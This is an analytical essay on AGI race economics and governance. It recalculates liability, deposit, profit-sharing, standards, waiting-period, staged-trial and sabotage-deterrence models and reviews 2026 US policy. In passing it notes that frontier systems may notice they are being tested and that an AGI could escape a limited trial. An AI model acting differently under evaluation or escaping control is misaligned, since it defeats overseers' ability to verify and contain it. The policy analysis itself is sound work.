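In the usual example, the launch cost is 1, the safety probability is 0.9, a catastrophe causes each developer a loss $D$ of 10, and the winner takes all. A liability of 10 raises the entry threshold from 1.11 to 2.22, and a liability of 20 raises it to 3.33, where the planner would enter. In general, the liability has to be $2D$, because the planner counts both developers' losses and a developer in a race counts neither. A lone developer already counts its own loss, so a liability of 10 would be enough. If eight other countries also stood to lose 10 each, the liability in a race would have to be 100.

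Tan concludes that a liability of $2D$ eliminates the suicide region, but this is true only from society's point of view. The leader's own break-even threshold also rises, to 4.44, so a developer that enters at 3.33 still expects to lose 1, as it would by following. Society breaks even because the developer's liability payment goes to somebody else.

Nobody could collect money from a developer if a catastrophe killed everyone, and a survivable disaster could still bankrupt the developer. Tan therefore wants developers to deposit the money before release, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it if they released without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong.

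This differs from the formula, in which the leader pays only if the system is unsafe. A much smaller deposit deters a developer that is certain to forfeit it. A deposit of 2 has the same effect as a liability of 20 that falls due one time in ten. If a launch costs $10 billion, the deposit is $20 billion instead of $200 billion. A deposit of 2.22 is enough even if money is worthless after a catastrophe. Tan worries that no company or state could post $2D$, but the rule as described would not require it.

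The certificate then matters more than the deposit. A certified developer forfeits nothing, so its threshold falls back to 1.11, and the rule's effect depends on what the certifier demands. A developer whose AGI is worth more than 3.33 would also rather forfeit the deposit than lose the race. Tan accepts that liability alone may fail for this reason.

Tan also replies that liability influences developers before any failure, because they can't tell whether a failure would be survivable and so can't ignore the liability. This is partly right. If a developer thinks that half of catastrophes would leave someone to collect, a liability of 20 counts as 10, and the threshold rises to 2.22 instead of 3.33.

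### Giving the follower a share

With no liability, the entry threshold equals the planner's when

$$I=(1-2S)\,\bigl[I+2(1-\pi)D\bigr]$$

In the example the bracket is 3, so $1-2S$ and $S$ must both be one third, the share at which, as shown earlier, the three thresholds coincide and the gap closes. Tan would bring this about with a windfall clause, an idea from O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) in which developers promise in advance to share any extraordinary profits. Tan's formula fits such a clause better than an ordinary market, because under the clause the follower does collect its share without building anything.

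The loser must believe that the winner will hand over the promised share. If it thinks the probability of that is one half, a promised third is worth a sixth, and the threshold drops to 1.67. This belief will be hardest to sustain in the case that worries Tan most, where the winner dominates every other state and nobody can force it to share. A share also has less effect on a developer that distrusts its rival's system. If each developer thinks the other's system is safe with probability 0.85, the threshold with a one-third share is 1.58.

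Combining the remedies makes each less demanding. These pairs all put the first entry at 3.33:

| Follower's share | Liability if the system is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 10% | 14 |
| One sixth | 10 |
| 25% | 5 |
| One third | 0 |

Nobody knows $D$ or $\pi$, so Tan would rather set the share too high than too low, arguing that the losses from delay are finite and recoverable. But at a share of one half, neither developer would ever choose to go first, because the leader would pay for the launch and receive no more than its rival. The losses are also not recoverable for someone who dies of a disease that a safe AGI would have cured.

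### Minimum standards

A regulator can also forbid release until a system is good enough, which works better than a tax in Qi's model. In Qi's example, a tax equal to the harm delays the first release from 0.38 years to 0.78, while the planner would wait 2.64 years. The tax makes a bad system less profitable, but the first developer to release still gets the larger market share. If the standard takes 2.64 years to meet, no developer can gain by hurrying.

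Qi also states that any quality standard between the unregulated level and the planner's makes society better off. This isn't quite true in the corrected equilibrium, where the leader releases early and the follower releases later. The table uses the earlier case with slower progress ($\gamma=0.5$), a leader's share of 0.6 and a harm weight of 1.

| Time needed to meet the standard | Release dates (years) | Total benefit, net of harm |
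|---|---|---|
| No standard | 1.14 and 3.58 | 0.181 |
| 1.6 years | Both at 1.6 | 0.125 |
| 2.5 years | Both at 2.5 | 0.428 |
| 4.3 years (the planner's date) | Both at 4.3 | 0.557 |
| 6 years | Both at 6 | 0.519 |

The weakest standard improves the leader's system slightly, but it also brings the second release forward by two years. Once the leader has to wait 1.6 years, its rival does better by releasing on the same day and taking half the market than by releasing later and taking 40%. Standards do harm only in a narrow range here, from about 1.6 to 1.7 years. Setting the standard too strict is a much smaller mistake than setting it too weak.

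The standard would be hard to write. Qi points out that the European Union has repeatedly missed its dates for the technical standards behind its AI Act, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may only cause delay. Developers can also release first in countries without a standard. In Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), minimum safety levels raise spending on safety, but strict ones may drive the provider in the economic model out of the market. Tsoy models ordinary errors, such as bad legal advice, but not catastrophes. For AGI, the standard would have to measure safety in systems that may notice they are being tested.

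### Do waiting periods make systems worse?

Qi finds that a compulsory wait between announcing a system and releasing it lowers quality. The developer must stop work on the system when it announces, just as a drug company can't reformulate a drug under review. Qi argues that developers facing a wait of $\Delta$ years therefore announce $\Delta$ years sooner and release a worse system on the same date as they would have without the wait.

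The argument fails. If the leader announces at time $a$, it is indifferent between leading and following when

$$\alpha\,e^{-r(a+\Delta)}q(a)=(1-\alpha)\,e^{-r(t_M+\Delta)}q(t_M)$$

Both sides of the condition contain $e^{-r\Delta}$. Dividing by it leaves the condition for a market without a wait, so $a=t^*$ and the wait doesn't change when the developer announces. Qi does this division in the appendix and notes that it restores the original condition, but then writes that $a=t^*-\Delta$, which doesn't follow. With a six-month wait, a developer that announced at 0.64 years would earn 0.147, but it could earn 0.221 by letting its rival go first.

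Qi is also wrong that a wait would improve quality if developers could keep working through it, at least for a short wait. Developers would then care only about the release date, so they would announce six months early and release when they had always planned to.

| Rule | Announcement (years) | First release (years) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 1.14 | 1.14 | 0.44 |
| Six months, work stops (Qi's answer) | 0.64 | 1.14 | 0.27 |
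| Six months, work stops (corrected) | 1.14 | 1.64 | 0.44 |
| Six months, work continues | 0.64 | 1.14 | 0.44 |

So the claim that waiting periods worsen quality does not hold, but neither kind of wait improves the system by itself. For a wait to improve the system, it should start only when the developer hands over a finished system, and the developer should be allowed to repair faults during the wait but not to add capabilities. The developer then can't start the wait early and has useful work to do until release.

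### Approval in two stages

A review is worth more if the regulator can act on what it finds. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a two-step rule. The regulator first decides whether to allow release or require a trial on a limited number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to approve the system for everyone or withdraw it.

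The case against relying on liability is that developers may be more optimistic than the regulator. In Tan's example, suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 10% but both developers put it at 1%. A liability of 20 then raises their entry threshold only from 1.01 to 1.21, because they think they are unlikely to have to pay it. A tax on expected harm, collected in advance, avoids part of this problem. But Guerreiro and colleagues show that the right tax is lower for developers who are more pessimistic. Every developer would therefore claim to be a pessimist. The two-stage rule works even if the regulator doesn't know what developers believe.

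The regulator also has to set the size of the trial, because developers would choose one that is too large. Suppose the chance of learning whether a system is safe is the square root of the share of the population in the trial. If the knowledge is worth 4 and exposing everybody would cost society 10, the best trial covers 4% of people. A developer that bore only a quarter of the cost would choose 64%.

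Financial regulators already run trials of this kind. Guerreiro and colleagues count more than 50 that have followed Britain's example since 2015, and they see Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a voluntary version. Their model has only one developer, so it doesn't cover how a rival would respond. A compulsory trial should restrain two rivals under the same regulator, since neither can skip it, but it gives an advantage to a rival abroad. In the model, the harm from a trial also grows in proportion to the number of users. That is reasonable for fraud or misinformation, but an AGI that escaped from a trial with a thousand people could harm everyone.

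### A matchmaker that taxes cooperation

All these rules need an authority that can compel developers, and no such authority stands above the United States and China. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a voluntary alternative. A matchmaker pairs developers that could gain by sharing chips, data or research, charges them a fee for each deal and spends the money on safety research. (A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges people for the harm they cause others.)

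The fee is necessary because cooperation can lead to earlier deployment. Suppose two developers each have an AGI worth 1, just below the entry threshold of 1.11. Pooling their resources raises each system's worth to 1.2. The threshold is still 1.11, so one of them enters immediately, after less safety research than if they had never cooperated.

Kapelko sets the fee equal to the expected harm from this acceleration:

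$$r^*=\lambda e^{-\lambda\tau}\,D\,\frac{2(k-1)}{\mu}$$

Here $\lambda e^{-\lambda\tau}$ is the safety gained from another year of research, $k$ is the factor by which cooperation multiplies value, and $\mu$ is the yearly growth of AGI's value. Kapelko expects large developers to gain far more from a deal than any reasonable fee. With the numbers used here, whether the gain exceeds the fee depends on growth. If ten years of research have brought safety to 0.9 and value grows by 10% a year, the fee is 0.92 but the deal is worth 0.4 to the pair, so they refuse. At 30% growth the fee is 0.31 and they accept. If the loss from a catastrophe is 100 instead of 10, they refuse again. A voluntary scheme with the correct fee therefore loses its members when the danger is greatest. Refusal avoids the acceleration but leaves the safety fund empty.

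If the deals go ahead, the fund makes AGI safer until the gap between entering and breaking even closes. In the example, the gap closes at a safety probability of 92.5% if the follower gets 30% of the prize, and 99.9% if it gets 1%. If the winner takes all, the gap never closes. When safety research starts from a low base, doubling the fund's income shortens the time needed to close the gap by only about 30%. Kapelko also finds that if too much of the funded work improves capabilities, no amount of money lets safety catch up in time.

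### Checking what a rival is doing

A simpler weakness of agreements is that each developer can gain by breaking them. If two developers in Qi's slower case promise to wait 3.58 years, each expects a payoff of 0.291, compared with 0.233 in the race. But a developer that released a day early would get 0.349. Qi therefore finds that voluntary commitments work only if others can observe a breach and punish it.

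Within one country, a government can send inspectors into companies or give outside evaluators a legal right to be there. Between states, no court can order an inspection, so a government has to rely on what its rival permits and what it can observe itself. Large data centers are hard to hide, but their size shows only how fast a country could race, not whether it is racing. Tan suggests independent audits and hardware that monitors how much computing power a developer uses. These would also make Tan's deposits enforceable, because a deposit can't be forfeited for lack of a certificate unless someone can check the certificate.

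Near the end of a race, good information can lead a laggard to rush, which is Tan's breakout problem. Suppose the laggard's system is safe with probability 0.5 and it learns that a rival with a safety probability of 0.9 is about to release. Under winner-takes-all, the laggard releases first if AGI is worth more than 10. If the follower receives a third of the prize, the laggard releases first only if AGI is worth more than 150. This strongly supports Tan's advice to combine monitoring with a shared prize.

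### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, for states that don't trust each other. Any state that tries to seize a dangerous lead in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, with attacks on data centers.

In Tan's terms, suppose sabotage stops any release with probability $s$, after the developer has paid for the launch. If the winner takes all, the entry threshold becomes

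$$V=\frac{I}{(1-s)\pi}$$

A one-half chance of sabotage raises it from 1.11 to 2.22, and a two-thirds chance raises it to 3.33, as much as a liability of 20 does. The loss from a catastrophe cancels out here too, but it affects whether a state would carry out the threat. A follower that lets its rival release expects to lose 1. Sabotage that works two times in three reduces that expected loss by 0.67, so the follower would accept up to a 6.7% risk of a war in which it would lose 10. If the loss from a catastrophe were 100, the follower would accept up to a 67% risk of the same war.

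Critics, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford and RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, doubt that states could see a decisive lead coming, agree on what would justify an attack, or stop a project for good. The first doubt is stronger now that developers keep their best models in-house. A leader that thinks it can finish before its rival notices also has a reason to hide its work, which makes verification harder. The threat of attack is most useful for getting states to agree to inspections, but the danger is greatest if they have to rely on it.

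### What the United States has done so far

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asks developers to let the government examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities determines whether the order covers it, and that the 30 days come before even trusted partners get access. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, though *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the disclaimer applies only to the section it appears in.

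If every developer waits a month, each loses about 0.3% of its system's value at 4% interest, and the order of release stays the same. If only one waits and so loses its lead, its market share in Qi's case falls from 60% to 40%. A voluntary wait therefore costs little only if rivals wait too. According to Mondaq, developers may have little choice, because a company that refused would risk damage to its reputation and national-security scrutiny. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider building the 30 days into their release plans. A developer that runs them alongside its own final tests may lose no time.

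Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). This showed that a government can reverse a market entry if the model runs on the developer's own servers.

The risk of a forced withdrawal affects entry much as sabotage does, and a developer that put this risk at one half would double its threshold for entering. But the risk encourages safety only if safer systems are less likely to be withdrawn, and developers can't count on that without published criteria. LawAI criticizes acting against an AI company without due process, under legal powers that weren't designed for frontier AI, and wants Congress to replace those powers with legislation.

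*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals that were before Congress on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so it comes closest to a minimum standard. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions of their models that harm third parties. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding safety standards. These provisions cover approval and liability but would not change the winner's prize.

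The companies also disagree about the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's proposal, whose evaluator can't stop a release, with Anthropic's, under which the government can block or reverse one. Amodei compares Anthropic's proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft. An evaluator that can report but not block changes a developer's payoff only if customers, investors or courts respond to the report.

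### A wait before AI builds better AI

Amodei's newer proposal concerns research inside the company. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this waiting period as one of five principles, along with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a general slowing of the frontier.

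The wait reduces the advantage of being ahead in research. In the earlier example, a developer six months ahead had a private model that doubled its research speed, and its lead grew to twelve months. If it can't use the model for research in the first 90 days, its lead grows only to about nine months. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. If only American companies waited, the delay could use up between a third and two thirds of their lead over China, which Amodei thinks is 6 to 12 months.

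The rule could also bring market entry forward. A developer barred from using its newest model for research has less reason to keep it in-house, and selling it brings in money immediately. In the $10 billion case, internal use worth half the system's value had raised the entry threshold from $20 billion to $40 billion. A required wait before research use should therefore come with a test before release. The wait should also apply to companies that buy the model, or a rival could use it for research that its own developer isn't allowed to do.

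This rule would be harder to enforce than a release date, because only someone with access to a company's systems can tell whether its engineers used a new model to fix a training program. Enforcing the wait therefore depends on the proposal to place evaluators inside companies.

### Do the rules protect incumbents?

Karpf objects to letting AI companies, and Amodei in particular, decide how the industry should be regulated. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the companies they are meant to restrain.

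The strength of the objection depends on the rule. A $20 billion deposit would keep out almost everyone except today's largest developers. Fixed costs also burden small companies more. A $50 million audit adds 0.5% to the cost of a $10 billion launch and 50% to the cost of a $100 million one. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July varied its requirements by developer size to try to avoid this, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

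Other rules hurt the leader most. A windfall clause takes money from the winner, and a wait that applies only to models that advance the frontier lets followers catch up. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would be an odd choice for a company that only wanted to protect its lead, unless it expected to lose that lead soon.

Keeping newcomers out could make the race safer, since in most of the models with several rivals, danger grows with the number of rivals. But like a merger, it would raise prices and concentrate power. Under licensing, this problem is worst when approval is slow. If a review takes six months, a newcomer has nothing to sell in the meantime, while an established company keeps selling the model the regulator approved last year.
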